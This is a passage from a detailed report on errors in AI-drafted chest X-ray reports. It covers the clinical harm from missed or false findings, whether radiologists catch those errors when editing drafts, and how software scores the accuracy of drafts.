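|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | A needle or drain in a chest with no air to remove | Discharge with a collapsed lung | "Possible" for an obvious one delays treatment while the patient has another X-ray | Minutes on a ventilator, otherwise hours to days |
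| Feeding tube in the lung | Staff replace a well-placed tube, and feeding starts late | Feed or drugs enter the lung | Staff may take "probably in the stomach" as permission to feed | Hours |
| Breathing tube too deep | Staff pull back a well-placed tube, which may slip out | One lung gets little air and can collapse | A vague position delays the adjustment | Minutes to hours |
| Lung nodule | An unnecessary CT scan and weeks of worry | A cancer grows unnoticed | "Probably a nipple shadow" ends the search | Months to years |
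| Pneumonia | Antibiotics for a patient who may need treatment for heart failure | An infection goes untreated | A flat "pneumonia" hides the chance of heart failure | Hours to days |
| Free air under the diaphragm | An unnecessary CT scan or call to a surgeon | A hole in the stomach or bowel goes untreated | Needless doubt costs little if the patient has a CT anyway | Hours |

False denials and omissions share a column because clinicians usually assume that a finding is absent if the report doesn't mention it. The two errors can have different effects when the clinician has asked a direct question. A doctor who wrote "pneumothorax?" on the request may phone the radiologist if the report never mentions one, but "No pneumothorax" appears to answer the question. Similarly, a nurse waiting for confirmation that a feeding tube is in the stomach isn't cleared to start feeding if the report leaves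 out the tube.

### Pneumothorax: drain, watch or discharge

A patient whose report describes a pneumothorax may not need a drain. The *British Thoracic Society Guideline for pleural disease* (Roberts, Rahman and colleagues) advises that doctors can consider leaving a primary spontaneous pneumothorax (one without an injury or known lung disease) alone, whatever its size, if the patient is an adult with few or no symptoms. Options for other patients include outpatient treatment, drawing the air out with a needle, and a drain.

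If a report wrongly rules out a pneumothorax, a young man with mild chest pain may therefore not miss any procedure, but he would miss follow-up and the advice on activity that the guideline recommends for every patient. The Northwestern patient who went home with a large pneumothorax was at greater risk.

A false report of a pneumothorax is most dangerous when the patient is already breathless, because it seems to explain the symptom. The doctor may insert a drain, which can cause bleeding or infection, while the real cause, such as a blood clot in the lungs, goes untreated.

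Patients on ventilators have the least time because the machine can force air through the tear in the lung until the pressure stops blood from returning to the heart. Doctors may then have to act on the patient's condition before any report arrives.

### Missed pneumothoraces in 10,000 emergency patients

Suppose that 10,000 emergency patients have a chest X-ray and MAIRA-2 drafts every report as accurately as it did in the Seoul study by Lim and colleagues. Suppose also that 2% of the patients have a pneumothorax, about the same share as in that study. There, the drafts stated 5 of the 9 pneumothoraces and wrongly stated one for 2 of the 469 patients who had none.

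missed = 200 × 4/9 = 89

falsely reported = 9,800 × 2/469 = 42

These are errors in drafts that no radiologist has checked yet. The 89 include both false denials and omissions. The next table applies the study's 95% confidence intervals to the same 10,000 patients and adds the radiologists' reports for comparison.

| | Missed | Plausible range | Falsely reported | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
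| MAIRA-2 drafts | 89 | 27 to 158 | 42 | 10 to 147 |
| Radiologists' reports | 44 | 6 to 120 | 21 | 0 to 118 |

The study had only nine cases, so each one represents about 22 of the 200 patients in the example. If MAIRA-2 had stated one more pneumothorax, the estimated number missed would fall from 89 to 67. The ranges for the model and the radiologists overlap so much that we can't tell from the study which misses more.

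Of the 9,847 MAIRA-2 drafts that did not state a pneumothorax, 89 would be wrong, or fewer than one in 100. A doctor could use such drafts for weeks without meeting an error and come to trust them, even though MAIRA-2 misses four in nine pneumothoraces.

It is unknown how many of these 89 patients would be harmed. Some would have a small pneumothorax that needs no procedure, and others would be so breathless that a doctor would look again.

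### Misplaced feeding and breathing tubes

A breathing tube that goes in too far usually enters the airway to the right lung, so the left lung gets little air. Staff often notice this from falling oxygen levels or by listening to the chest. A feeding tube in the lung can be harder to notice, especially in a sedated patient who cannot cough or complain.

*Placement of nasogastric tubes*, a report by England's Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch, describes the case of Fabian, a 26-year-old man in critical care after a bicycle accident. On 22 December 2018, a nurse inserted a new feeding tube. A test of the fluid drawn up through it gave an acidity reading typical of the stomach, so feeding began, but the tube was in his left lung.

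Fabian needed more and more oxygen. At 12:12 the next day he had a chest X-ray, and a trainee doctor read the new white area in the left lung as pneumonia. The tube was visible on the image, deep in the same lung. After a second X-ray at 00:29, another trainee noted "left sided infiltrates" and also missed the tube. Staff stopped the feed at 04:08 for a different reason, to reduce the carbon dioxide his body was producing. A consultant later saw the tube on the second X-ray.

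By then about 1,450 ml of feed had entered his lung. The feed had run for 35 hours, 16 of them after the first X-ray, so if the rate was steady, nearly half of it went in after someone could have seen the mistake. Two days later Fabian had a large pneumothorax and needed a chest drain. He went home on 8 January.

The doctors had ordered the X-rays to find out why he was getting worse, and HSIB concluded that they missed the tube because their attention was elsewhere. They read the images themselves, as hospital policy allowed, without a formal radiology report. An AI draft that described the white area but omitted the tube would repeat their error. One that read "Feeding tube in satisfactory position" could do more harm, because staff would take it as confirmation.

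Such cases are rare but often serious. NHS Improvement's *Patient Safety Alert Stage 2 NG tube resource set* (2019) reports 95 incidents among more than 3 million tubes between September 2011 and March 2016 in which fluid or medication entered the airways or the space around the lungs. According to HSIB, the patient died in 32 of them. The most common error was misreading of X-rays, mostly by medical staff who had apparently not had the required training.

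A correct reading can also prevent harm. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory analysed misplaced feeding tubes in that state's incident reports and found that chest X-rays had revealed almost half of them.

### Lung nodules: follow-up CT or a late diagnosis

HSIB's *Missed detection of lung cancer on chest X-rays* describes a slower kind of harm. Tracey, who was 49 and had never smoked, saw her GP in 2019 about a persistent cough and breathlessness. Three consultant radiologists reported on three X-rays over eight months, and none identified a possible cancer. The first radiologist was unsure about the edge of the heart and asked for a side view. The second reported that the side view showed nothing significant. In February 2020 a CT scan showed cancer that had spread through both lungs.

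Experts disagreed about how much the delay had harmed her. The hospital concluded that the harm was severe and permanent, because a CT scan in June 2019 would probably have led to a diagnosis at an earlier stage. An independent lung specialist thought that the cancer had already spread by May 2019, in deposits too small for an X-ray to show. In that case the delay probably changed her treatment little, though she had symptoms for longer.

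Radiology Business' *Radiologists overlook lung lesion on X-ray* describes a similar case with a longer delay. Radiologists overlooked a patient's lesion in 2017 and again in 2019, when it had grown and no longer resembled a nipple shadow. A CT scan in December 2021 led to a diagnosis of stage 3 lung cancer. The account suggests that recognising the lesion in 2019 would probably have led to a cancer diagnosis that year.

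False affirmations also affect care, since each one may lead to an unnecessary CT scan. AIRead's drafts reported a nodule in about one in eight of the Seoul patients who had none. According to HSIB, the UK has 8 CT scanners per million people, compared with a European average of 21.4, so unnecessary scans would lengthen the wait for patients like Tracey.

A correct report does not guarantee a timely diagnosis either. HSIB's *Failures in communication or follow-up of unexpected significant radiological findings* concerns a 76-year-old woman whose X-ray showed possible lung cancer. Her follow-up was delayed, and she died just over two months after the diagnosis.

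UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays* reports a trial of 93,326 X-rays at five English hospitals, in which software moved suspicious images up the queue. Radiologists reported these X-rays sooner, but patients did not start treatment earlier, and their cancers were diagnosed at a similar stage. Patients waited as long as before for appointments and CT scans. The trial tested the order in which X-rays were read, not the wording of reports, so it does not show that a missed nodule is harmless.

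### Pneumonia or heart failure: antibiotics or diuretics

Infection and heart failure can both make a patient breathless and the lungs look white on an X-ray. Bacterial pneumonia needs antibiotics, while heart failure usually needs diuretics, which make the body pass the excess fluid as urine. If a report wrongly says that a patient with heart failure has pneumonia, the fluid may keep building up for hours. The opposite mistake can lead a doctor to remove fluid from a patient with a serious infection who needs more fluid.

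A 79-year-old man in the Seoul study was short of breath. His X-ray had faint signs of congestion, and CT confirmed thickening of the partitions in the lungs, which fluid can cause. The drafts from MAIRA-2 and MedVersa did not mention it.

Misread X-rays change who gets antibiotics. In *Pediatric chest radiograph interpretation in a real-life setting*, an expert panel reviewed the X-rays of about 1,370 children and concluded that misreading had led to unnecessary antibiotics in 122 cases (8.9%). According to the radiologists' readings, another 79 children (5.8%) should have had antibiotics that their doctors had not recommended.

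A report of no pneumonia does not always stop doctors from prescribing antibiotics. Doctors in one Swedish county prescribed them to 55% of 696 patients whose imaging showed no pneumonia, according to *Antibiotic Treatment for Lower Respiratory Tract Infections in Primary Care*. In *Use of chest X-ray in the assessment of community acquired pneumonia*, doctors prescribed them after about one in four negative X-rays. Prescribing after a negative report wastes antibiotics when the report is right, but it protects some patients when the report is wrong.

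Hedged reports leave more of the diagnosis to the clinician. *Automated identification of pneumonia in chest radiograph reports in critically ill patients* found that 42% of nearly 2,500 intensive-care reports could not be classed as positive or negative for pneumonia, and only 6.5% were conclusive or nearly so. Intensive-care clinicians are used to combining such reports with temperature, blood tests and the patient's response to treatment. An overconfident draft might lead them to stop looking for other causes too early.

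### Free air under the diaphragm

Air beneath the diaphragm, the muscle under the lungs, can mean that the stomach or bowel has a hole in it. Leaking contents can cause a severe infection within hours, so the patient may need an urgent operation. But some air there is normal after recent abdominal surgery, so a draft written without the patient's history could report the air correctly and still cause unnecessary alarm.

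Only one patient in the Seoul study had free air on CT, which is far too few to estimate how often models miss it. The radiologist's report and all five drafts missed the free air in that patient, and AIRead's draft reported it in a different patient who had none. Severe abdominal pain would normally lead a doctor to order a CT scan anyway. Missing free air is more dangerous in patients who feel less pain, such as some elderly people, and in sedated patients who cannot describe their pain.

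### When other information prevents harm

Clinicians can often catch an error in a report by looking at the image themselves. Emergency doctors can recognise a large pneumothorax, and a consultant's second look stopped Fabian being given more feed. This check works less well for subtle findings. An emergency doctor who looked at Tracey's third X-ray before the formal report also saw nothing of concern.

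Symptoms can also contradict a report. Two X-ray reports had identified no cancer in Tracey, but she had an urgent CT scan because she had developed chest pain and her breathing was getting worse. By then she had spent months hearing that stress might be the cause.

Later X-rays offer another chance to catch an error, but their readings are not wholly independent of the earlier report. Radiologists tend to repeat the impression in that report, a bias that HSIB calls "satisfaction of report". In Hong Kong, as many as eight doctors missed abnormalities on the X-rays of three patients, two of whom had lung cancer, Peace Chiu reported in the *South China Morning Post*. A signed AI draft that wrongly says a finding is absent could influence later readers through the same bias.

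These protections are weaker in some settings than in others:

- **At night**, fewer senior doctors are available to look again. The trainee who read Fabian's second X-ray did so at 01:20, and the consultant saw the tube on a later ward round.
- **In primary care**, the GP often has only the report, and the patient is at home. GPs see many people with a long-lasting cough and few with lung cancer. HSIB notes that about one in five lung cancers are missed on chest X-rays, and warns that a report without cancer can falsely reassure them.
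- **In screening**, the patient has no symptoms to contradict the report and no treating doctor who is looking for a cause. The next X-ray may be a year or more away.

A draft that omits a nodule is therefore especially risky in a health check.

### Patients who read the report first

Patients opened 44% of radiology reports before the doctor who ordered the scan did, according to research cited in Imaging Technology News' *When Patients Read Radiology Reports First* (2026). If a signed report wrongly describes a mass, the patient may spend days fearing cancer before a doctor can explain or correct it. If a report wrongly rules out a finding, the patient may decide not to go back to the doctor. After her GP told her that her X-rays were clear, Tracey began to doubt her symptoms: "I was so convinced it was stress and in my head."

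Some patients ask a chatbot to explain their report. A chatbot that has only the text cannot detect that the draft left out a nodule, and may repeat the error in simpler, more reassuring language. Patients can notice some mistakes, such as a reference to an operation they never had or pain recorded on the wrong side, but they can't check whether a shadow is a nodule.

### Looking for harm from AI drafts

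Few incident records involve AI of any kind. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority's *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events* (2025) describes a limited sample from the state's database. In that sample, AI caused or contributed to a few events, some by misreading an image, but more often it caught something a person had missed. The authority warns that staff may not know AI was involved, or may not mention it.

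*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counted 489 adverse events linked to other AI devices and reported to American regulators, including 30 injuries and one death. These figures cover many kinds of device and cannot be used to calculate how often AI causes harm, because nobody knows how many patients the devices served.

Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, also conclude that, for medical AI in general, researchers have documented the hazards but not how often they injure patients. Their review includes a study of 16 Kenyan clinics where a language model advised clinicians. Reviewers found harmful advice in 115 of 1,469 visits, and 67 of those recommendations reached the final notes. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days. Wrong advice can evidently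 enter the record without a measurable effect on patients, but 14 days of follow-up is too short to detect a cancer diagnosed a year late.

In August 2026 ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, opened its incident-reporting network to AI errors (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). Errors in AI drafts are particularly hard for these networks to trace because the radiologist signs the final report. Unless the department keeps the original draft, an investigator who finds a missed pneumothorax may be unable to tell whether the model or the radiologist made the mistake.

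## Do radiologists catch the errors when they edit a draft?

Radiologists catch some of the errors, but none of the main studies measured what share. In studies where radiologists edited AI drafts, their signed reports were about as accurate as reports written without a draft, or slightly better. In mammography experiments, radiologists often followed advice that researchers had deliberately made wrong. Both results can be true, since a draft can help with most patients and mislead the radiologist about the few for whom it is wrong.

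### Reading an image and checking a sentence

A radiologist reading an X-ray afresh searches the image and then describes what they saw, whereas one editing a draft starts from the text and looks for a reason to change it. If the draft reads "Small right pneumothorax", the radiologist knows which part of which lung to check. Checking "No consolidation, pneumothorax or effusion" means examining most of the image. If the draft omits a nodule, nothing in the text prompts the radiologist to look for it.

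Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own judgment, weakens these checks. It can lead a radiologist to agree with a wrong sentence, or to stop searching because the draft looks complete. The systematic review by Huang, Zhu and Ni cites earlier work suggesting that the bias is strongest when checking is complex. Checking a chest X-ray report properly repeats the work the draft was meant to save, because the radiologist has to read the X-ray again.

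Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first estimate. If a draft describes a white patch as atelectasis and the radiologist would have called it pneumonia, they may settle on "atelectasis or pneumonia". That is better than the draft but weaker than the report they would have written alone. The same tendency affects someone correcting a resident's draft.

Radiologists could protect themselves by forming their own opinion of the image before they read the draft. At Northwestern, though, the draft is ready within seconds of the X-ray, so it can be on the screen before the radiologist has examined the image.

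### From errors in the draft to errors in the signed report

A simple relation connects the two:

errors in signed report = errors in draft × share not caught + errors the radiologist adds

The last term covers mistakes such as deleting a true finding or dictating the wrong side. The Mayo Clinic study of MAIRA-X by Sharma and colleagues gives some realistic numbers to put in. Its drafts had 0.29 errors each, and the radiologists' original reports had 0.22. If radiologists added no errors of their own, they would have to catch about a quarter of the draft errors for the signed reports to match the originals:

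0.29 × 0.76 + 0 = 0.22

If radiologists added 0.05 errors per report, they would have to catch about 41% of the errors in the drafts to match the original reports. The study counted 0.06 critical errors per draft and 0.03 per original, so they would have to catch half of the critical errors even if they added none.

The relation leaves out findings that a good draft includes but the radiologist alone would have missed. Researchers can see this benefit only by comparing signed reports with reports written unaided. The share of errors caught is also an average over very different kinds of error. For example, a radiologist might delete nine in ten invented pneumothoraces but find only one in five omitted nodules.

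To measure the share, researchers have to know a draft's errors before anyone edits it, then check whether they remain in the signed report. Most studies instead compare signed reports written with and without drafts, which gives only the total on the left of the equation.

### Experiments with drafts

Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, came closest to measuring the share of errors that readers catch, because they planted the errors themselves, though in reports on chest CT scans rather than X-rays. Three readers, a board-certified radiologist and two residents, each reported on 20 scans, ten with an AI draft and ten with a standard template. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote the drafts by inserting findings from the original reports into the template. For half of the scans, it also introduced one to three errors, such as false or missing findings.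 An experienced radiologist then checked the signed reports for clinically significant errors.

Reports that began as AI drafts had 0.27 such errors on average, and the others had 0.38. That works out at 8 errors in 30 reports against 11 in 29, since a recording fault removed one report. With so few errors, a rough calculation that treats them as independent gives a range from a 72% reduction to a 75% increase. Acosta and colleagues did not report how many of the planted errors survived, so we cannot tell how many of the eight were errors that readers overlooked in the draft and how many they made themselves.

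The comparison group was also editing prefilled text. The standard template listed every finding as absent, with sentences such as "No pleural effusion or pneumothorax", so a reader who overlooked an effusion and left the sentence unchanged would sign a false report. Many radiologists already work this way without AI. In the AI drafts, the software highlighted every abnormal finding, right or wrong. Highlighting draws attention to an invented finding, but a finding deliberately left out of the draft would be covered by text that looked like the rest of the normal template.

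The readers' median time was 435 seconds with the drafts and 573 without them, but one of the three took longer on average with the drafts (1,015 seconds instead of 947). Four of the seven authors work part-time for a2z Radiology AI, which one of them co-founded. The pilot study shows that the experiment is feasible but provides almost no evidence about how many errors radiologists catch in X-ray drafts.

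Eun Kyoung Hong and colleagues tested real drafts on chest X-rays in a reader study that *Radiology* published in March 2025. Five radiologists read 758 X-rays, first without drafts and then with drafts from Soombit.ai's AIRead. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *Study*, a news article on the research, the average reading time fell from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds. The researchers checked the accuracy of the reports on a subset of 258 X-rays, and sensitivity rose for most findings:

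| Finding | Sensitivity without drafts | Sensitivity with drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Lung opacity | 28.8% | 51.3% |
| Consolidation | 56.8% | 74.7% |
| Pleural lesion | 77.7% | 87.4% |
| Widened mediastinum (the space between the lungs) | 84.3% | 90.8% |
| Lung nodule | 86.7% | 80.0% |

Nodules were the exception. Diagnostic Imaging attributes the 80% figure to AI-assisted reporting in one place and to the software itself in another. If the figure is for radiologists using the AI, they missed nodules that they had found without it. The percentages would fit 13 and 12 out of as few as 15 nodules, so the drop could be a single nodule.

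The five radiologists also performed more alike when they used drafts. Their sensitivity for abnormalities ranged from 54.2% to 80.7% without drafts and from 71.1% to 80.8% with them. Their specificity ranged from 84.9% to 93.4% without drafts and from 85.2% to 87.3% with them. The reader with the lowest sensitivity therefore gained at least 16.9 percentage points, but the false-alarm rate of the reader with the highest specificity rose from 6.6% to at least 12.7%.

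One would expect this pattern if all five relied on the same text. Sharing a text helps weaker readers most, and it makes readers more likely to make the same mistakes. A second opinion is therefore worth less if the colleague giving it has read the same draft.

Several things could have made the drafts look better than they were. The session with drafts came second, so familiarity with the images may explain part of the gain in speed and accuracy. Researchers from Soombit.ai took part in the study. In an accompanying editorial, Paul Babyn and Scott Adams pointed out that the model processed one X-ray at a time, without earlier images or the patient's history.

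### The nodule that two radiologists dropped

AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model validated in chest x-ray study* reproduces one X-ray from the study. Without a draft, three of the five radiologists reported a nodule. The AI draft described "scattered pulmonary granulomatous calcifications", small calcium deposits usually left by a healed infection. With the draft, four of the five adopted its wording, and only one still reported a nodule. This could be anchoring, or perhaps a useful correction.

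Neither AuntMinnie nor Diagnostic Imaging reports a CT scan or any other reference standard for this patient, so their accounts do not show whether the draft was right. A granuloma can look like a small nodule, and the two descriptions may refer to the same spot, but a nodule may need a CT scan while a calcified granuloma usually needs nothing. The draft may have spared the patient a scan, but if it was wrong, two radiologists dropped a possible cancer that they had found without help.

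This case would have counted as an improvement if the only measure were how often readers agreed. Hong's readers did agree slightly more when they had drafts.

### Drafts in routine use

In the reader studies, no patients were waiting and nobody acted on the reports. Huang and colleagues instead observed radiologists at Northwestern during their ordinary work. The radiologists signed 11,980 X-ray reports that began as AI drafts, about 82% of them for chest X-rays. The researchers compared these with the same number of reports that the same radiologists had written just before they started using the model.

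The radiologists took an average of 159.8 seconds per X-ray with the drafts and 189.2 without them, a saving of 15.5%. A control group of radiologists who did not use the model showed no comparable change. The saving is much smaller than the 42% in Hong's experiment, probably because documenting a real examination involves more than reading one image and typing a few words.

Other radiologists then reviewed 800 of the signed reports without knowing which had started as drafts. Half were chest X-rays, 200 with drafts and 200 without. The reviewers scored each report from 1 (disagreed with most of it) to 4 (every finding stated appropriately). Clinical accuracy and the frequency of omissions and extraneous content did not differ between reports with and without drafts. Reviewers agreed on the score for 64.5% of the chest X-ray reports.

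This is reassuring about large effects, but small ones could have gone unnoticed. Sharma's reviewers found critical errors in about 3% of radiologists' original reports. At that rate, each group of 200 chest X-ray reports would contain about six such reports. Even if drafts had doubled that to twelve, the difference could still be due to chance.

Corrections after signing did not change either. Radiologists added an addendum, a later note that corrects a report, to 16 reports before the model and 17 with it. That is about one report in 700, far below any estimate of how often reports are wrong, so addenda record only the errors that somebody noticed and went back to fix.

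The peer reviewers were judging a finished report, so they too were checking the sentences in it. They could miss an omission for the same reason the radiologist did.

Huang and colleagues did not assign cases at random. Radiologists with access to the model chose whether to use the template containing the draft, so they could have skipped it for X-rays that looked complicated. The comparison X-rays came from an earlier period, and the researchers matched them only by radiologist and by whether they showed the chest. They also did not count the errors in the unedited drafts or check which ones remained after editing. The edits show that radiologists changed the text, but not whether they corrected its errors.

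Aidoc has reported a better result for its own product, First Read, which is still investigational. The company's announcement of 30 November, published by Imaging Technology News as *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026), describes a preliminary review of more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray cases. Specialist radiologists scored the reports on a scale adapted from RADPEER, without knowing which had involved First Read.

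| | With First Read | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray reports the reviewers agreed with | 96.2% | 93.9% |
| Chest X-ray reports with a clinically significant discrepancy | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| CT reports the reviewers agreed with | 97.0% | 94.5% |
| CT reports with a clinically significant discrepancy | 2.4% | 4.4% |

For chest X-rays, that is 15 fewer significant discrepancies per 1,000 reports. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if only half of the 20,000 cases were X-rays, split equally between the two groups, the groups would have had about 165 and 240 discrepancies.

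Selection is a more serious concern, because the company's headline rates do not show how cases ended up in each group. If radiologists used First Read mainly for straightforward X-rays, or if the more careful radiologists adopted it first, its reports would have fewer discrepancies even if the drafts made no difference. A full paper would need to explain how cases were assigned, give the number of chest X-rays in each group and state how often the unedited drafts were wrong, because without that error rate readers cannot tell whether radiologists corrected bad drafts or simply signed good ones.

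### The cost of correcting a draft

Editing takes effort, which gives a busy radiologist a reason to leave a doubtful sentence alone. In their 2026 review, Huang, Zhu and Ni found mixed evidence on this burden and rated the certainty of the evidence on workflow as very low. Of the 101 studies they reviewed, 66 tested models that wrote reports with no clinician involved in the drafting, and only 15 tested drafting under a clinician's supervision.

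The clearest figures come from a study in which a language model drafted impressions from written findings. Radiologists spent 18.29 seconds editing each AI impression, compared with 12.20 seconds for the radiologist baseline, and changed 12.32 words compared with 5.74. In a brain MRI study, AI assistance cut reading time from 61 to 53 seconds, and junior radiologists benefited most. Neither study involved drafting from chest X-rays, where radiologists must check the text against an image as well as edit it.

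For chest X-rays, the evidence mostly shows that drafts save time, but timing alone cannot show whether radiologists are typing less or looking at the image less. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy* describes a 2026 crossover study of AI support, though not specifically of drafts, in which radiologists worked faster but no more accurately.

Another experiment by Hong and colleagues suggests that radiologists may check less as they get used to a model. Five radiologists read 756 chest X-rays with drafts from KARA-CXR, the model in Hwang's study. Their reading time fell by about a quarter, according to Applied Radiology's *AI-Generated Radiology Reports Show Promise in Reducing Reading Times* (2025). The share of drafts they approved without revision rose considerably during the study. The researchers, quoted in Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction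 in reading times with AI-generated reports*, attributed this rise to growing confidence.

Growing confidence in the drafts is good only if they are accurate enough to justify it. The radiologists may have learned that the model's unfamiliar phrasing was harmless and stopped rewriting it, or they may have become less careful. Only carelessness would leave more of the draft's errors in the signed reports. Hong's team recommended further research on how rising confidence affects radiologists' decisions.

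### When the advice is wrong

A comparison of average accuracy combines many good drafts with a few bad ones. Researchers in mammography have studied the effect of wrong suggestions separately. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. Each mammogram was shown with a suggested grade that supposedly came from AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

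Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the AI suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced group did better but still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. In a 2026 mammography experiment, wrong AI advice cut readers' sensitivity from 71% to 39%, so they found 32 fewer of every 100 cancers.

The effect may be smaller with chest X-ray drafts. Specialists often disagree on a BI-RADS grade, whereas a draft that denies a large pneumothorax is plainly wrong. Radiologists are also used to correcting residents' drafts, so they have practice at distrusting text that someone else wrote. And in Dratsch's experiment, as in most such experiments, the answers did not affect any patient's care.

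Other differences would make drafts more hazardous. A mammography reader who receives a suggestion still has to enter a grade, whereas a draft's errors go into the record unless the radiologist corrects them. A draft also covers dozens of findings at once. In the experiment, almost a third of the suggestions after the first ten were wrong. A false "No pneumothorax" is much rarer, so radiologists get fewer reminders to stay alert.

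The effect seen in mammography probably also occurs with chest X-rays, though probably not at the same size. The mammography results are a better guide for faint findings, such as a nodule partly hidden behind a rib, than for obvious ones.

In the earlier example, 200 of 10,000 emergency patients had a pneumothorax. The table shows how many pneumothoraces would be missing from the signed reports, at the same error rates, if radiologists edited MAIRA-2's drafts and never deleted a correctly reported pneumothorax.

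| How the radiologist works | Pneumothoraces missed, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Reads the X-ray without a draft | 44 |
| Edits the draft, but searches as well as when reading alone | 20 |
| Edits the draft, with sensitivity reduced by wrong advice as in the 2026 mammography experiment | 51 |
| Signs the draft unchanged | 89 |

The second row applies the radiologists' usual sensitivity of 78% to the 89 patients whom the drafts missed. The third reduces that sensitivity to 43%, the same proportional drop as from 71% to 39%. With the same drafts, the number of missed pneumothoraces would fall by more than half in the second row and rise slightly in the third. The two rows differ only in how much a wrong draft discourages the radiologist from looking.

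Both middle figures are probably too low, because they rest on the assumption that the pneumothoraces the model misses are no harder to see than others. A sliver of air too faint for the model to detect may well be too faint for the radiologist to see.

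## Can software catch the errors before the report is signed?

Software can catch some errors before sign-off. A program that checks only the text can find sentences that contradict each other. To catch a pneumothorax that the whole draft denies or leaves out, it also needs evidence from the X-ray, and that evidence can be wrong too. Researchers have mostly measured how well such programs detect errors, not whether radiologists who receive the warnings sign fewer wrong reports.

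### Scoring a draft by its words

The simplest way for software to check a draft is to compare it with a radiologist's report on the same X-ray. This works only in research, because a new X-ray has no such report yet, but it shows how hard it is for software to detect errors.

ROUGE-L, a score that researchers borrowed from work on text summaries, finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even if other words come between them:

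score = 2 × words in the series ÷ (words in the report + words in the draft)

Suppose the radiologist wrote "The heart is normal in size and there is no pneumothorax". One draft omits only the word "no". Another reads "Normal heart size. No pneumothorax."

draft without "no": 2 × 10 ÷ (11 + 10) = 0.95

correct short draft: 2 × 4 ÷ (11 + 5) = 0.50

The draft that falsely affirms the finding scores nearly twice as high as the correct one. On BLEU, a machine-translation score that counts matching runs of up to four words, the false draft scores 0.82 and the correct one 0. Leaving out the "no" affects scores less in longer reports. In a 50-word report, it lowers the ROUGE-L score by only 0.01.

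### Scoring a draft by its findings

A labeler avoids this problem because it records the report state of each finding instead of counting words. The scoring software runs the labeler on both texts and compares the states. In the example, the first draft loses marks because it affirms a pneumothorax that the radiologist denied, and the short draft gets full marks.

The labeler still has to work out which findings a "no" applies to. Cheng, Wen and Lu (2026), in *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports*, tested a set of keyword rules that searches up to 50 characters on either side of a finding for words such as "no". In "No focal consolidation, pulmonary nodule, pneumothorax or pleural effusion", the "No" comes 58 characters before "pleural effusion", so the rules would misread the sentence as reporting an effusion.

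Labels also leave out most of the detail. "Small left pleural effusion" and "Large right pleural effusion" get the same label. The CheXpert labeler has a single category for tubes and other devices, so it gives the same label to a feeding tube in the stomach and one in the lung.

*RadMatch*, from the Paris company Raidium, compares the findings themselves. It works in three steps:

1. **Extract.** A language model lists every finding in each report, including the normal ones, and ranks each as critical, urgent, notable or routine.
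2. **Match.** The model pairs findings that concern the same abnormality in the same organ, even if they conflict. "Right pneumothorax" and "No pneumothorax" therefore form one pair and count as one error, not as an omission plus an invented finding.
3. **Grade.** Fixed rules and the model compare each pair on ten attributes, including status, side, severity and certainty. A difference is major if it would change the patient's care.

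The table applies these steps to two invented reports.

| Radiologist's report | Draft | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Small right pneumothorax | No pneumothorax | Incorrect (a false denial) |
| Moderate left pleural effusion | Small left pleural effusion | Partly correct, if the difference is minor |
| Mildly enlarged heart | No mention | Missing (an omission) |
| No mention | Right lower lobe pneumonia | Unsupported (a false affirmation) |

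If the software ranks the enlarged heart as routine, the draft has two significant errors, one about the pneumothorax and one about the pneumonia. A radiologist can trace each error to a pair of statements, but could not do so from a single RADPEER score for the whole report.

Raidium's researchers tested how well several scores rank reports by the number of errors that radiologists found in them. They measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the two rankings always agree and about 0 if they are unrelated. They tested the scores on two collections, ReXVal, which contains reports from other patients, and RadEvalExpert, which contains reports written by drafting models.

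| Score | What it compares | ReXVal (all errors) | RadEvalExpert (significant errors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Runs of words | 0.35 | −0.03 |
| ROUGE-L | Words in the same order | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| SRR-BERT | Labels | 0.46 | 0.13 |
| GREEN | Errors that a language model counts in one pass | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| RadMatch | Matched findings | 0.79 | 0.52 |

On drafts from real models, word overlap gave almost no indication of which ones had more significant errors. RadMatch did much better, but the extra steps may not be the reason, because the same language model scored 0.81 and 0.56 when asked for a single count of significant errors. The main benefit of the three steps is that people can check the result. Radiologists who reviewed the software's decisions on 60 pairs of reports, 12 of them for chest X-rays, confirmed 93.6% of the errors it had counted, but agreed with the "significant" rating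 for only 75 of the 100 errors that had received it.

### What the scores reveal about drafting models

A low error count does not show that a model made good use of the X-ray. RadMatch compared ten chest X-ray models with a fixed template that describes every patient as normal. On MIMIC-CXR, the template averaged 2.53 significant errors per report and the best model 2.08, and only three of the ten models clearly beat the template. On a collection of mostly normal X-rays, the template averaged 0.38 errors and the best model 0.37. Over three collections, the models beat the template in 6 of 30 comparisons. All the template's errors are missed findings, whereas a model can miss fewer findings but cancel that gain by inventing others.

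The same project counted errors in detail, but in CT reports rather than chest X-ray drafts. The researchers had a language model rewrite each of 100 CT reports three times and told it to plant up to seven errors in each version. Two of four radiologists then compared each of the 300 versions with its original, without knowing which errors were planted. The radiologists logged 1,582 errors, of which 57% were hallucinations (findings that the original did not contain), 14% were errors of certainty and 9% were omissions.

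The researchers chose which errors to plant, so these proportions do not show which errors drafting models tend to make. In the Mayo Clinic's test of MAIRA-X, omissions accounted for most of the gap between the drafts and the radiologists' reports. The count of 1,582 also includes some errors twice, because two radiologists read each version.

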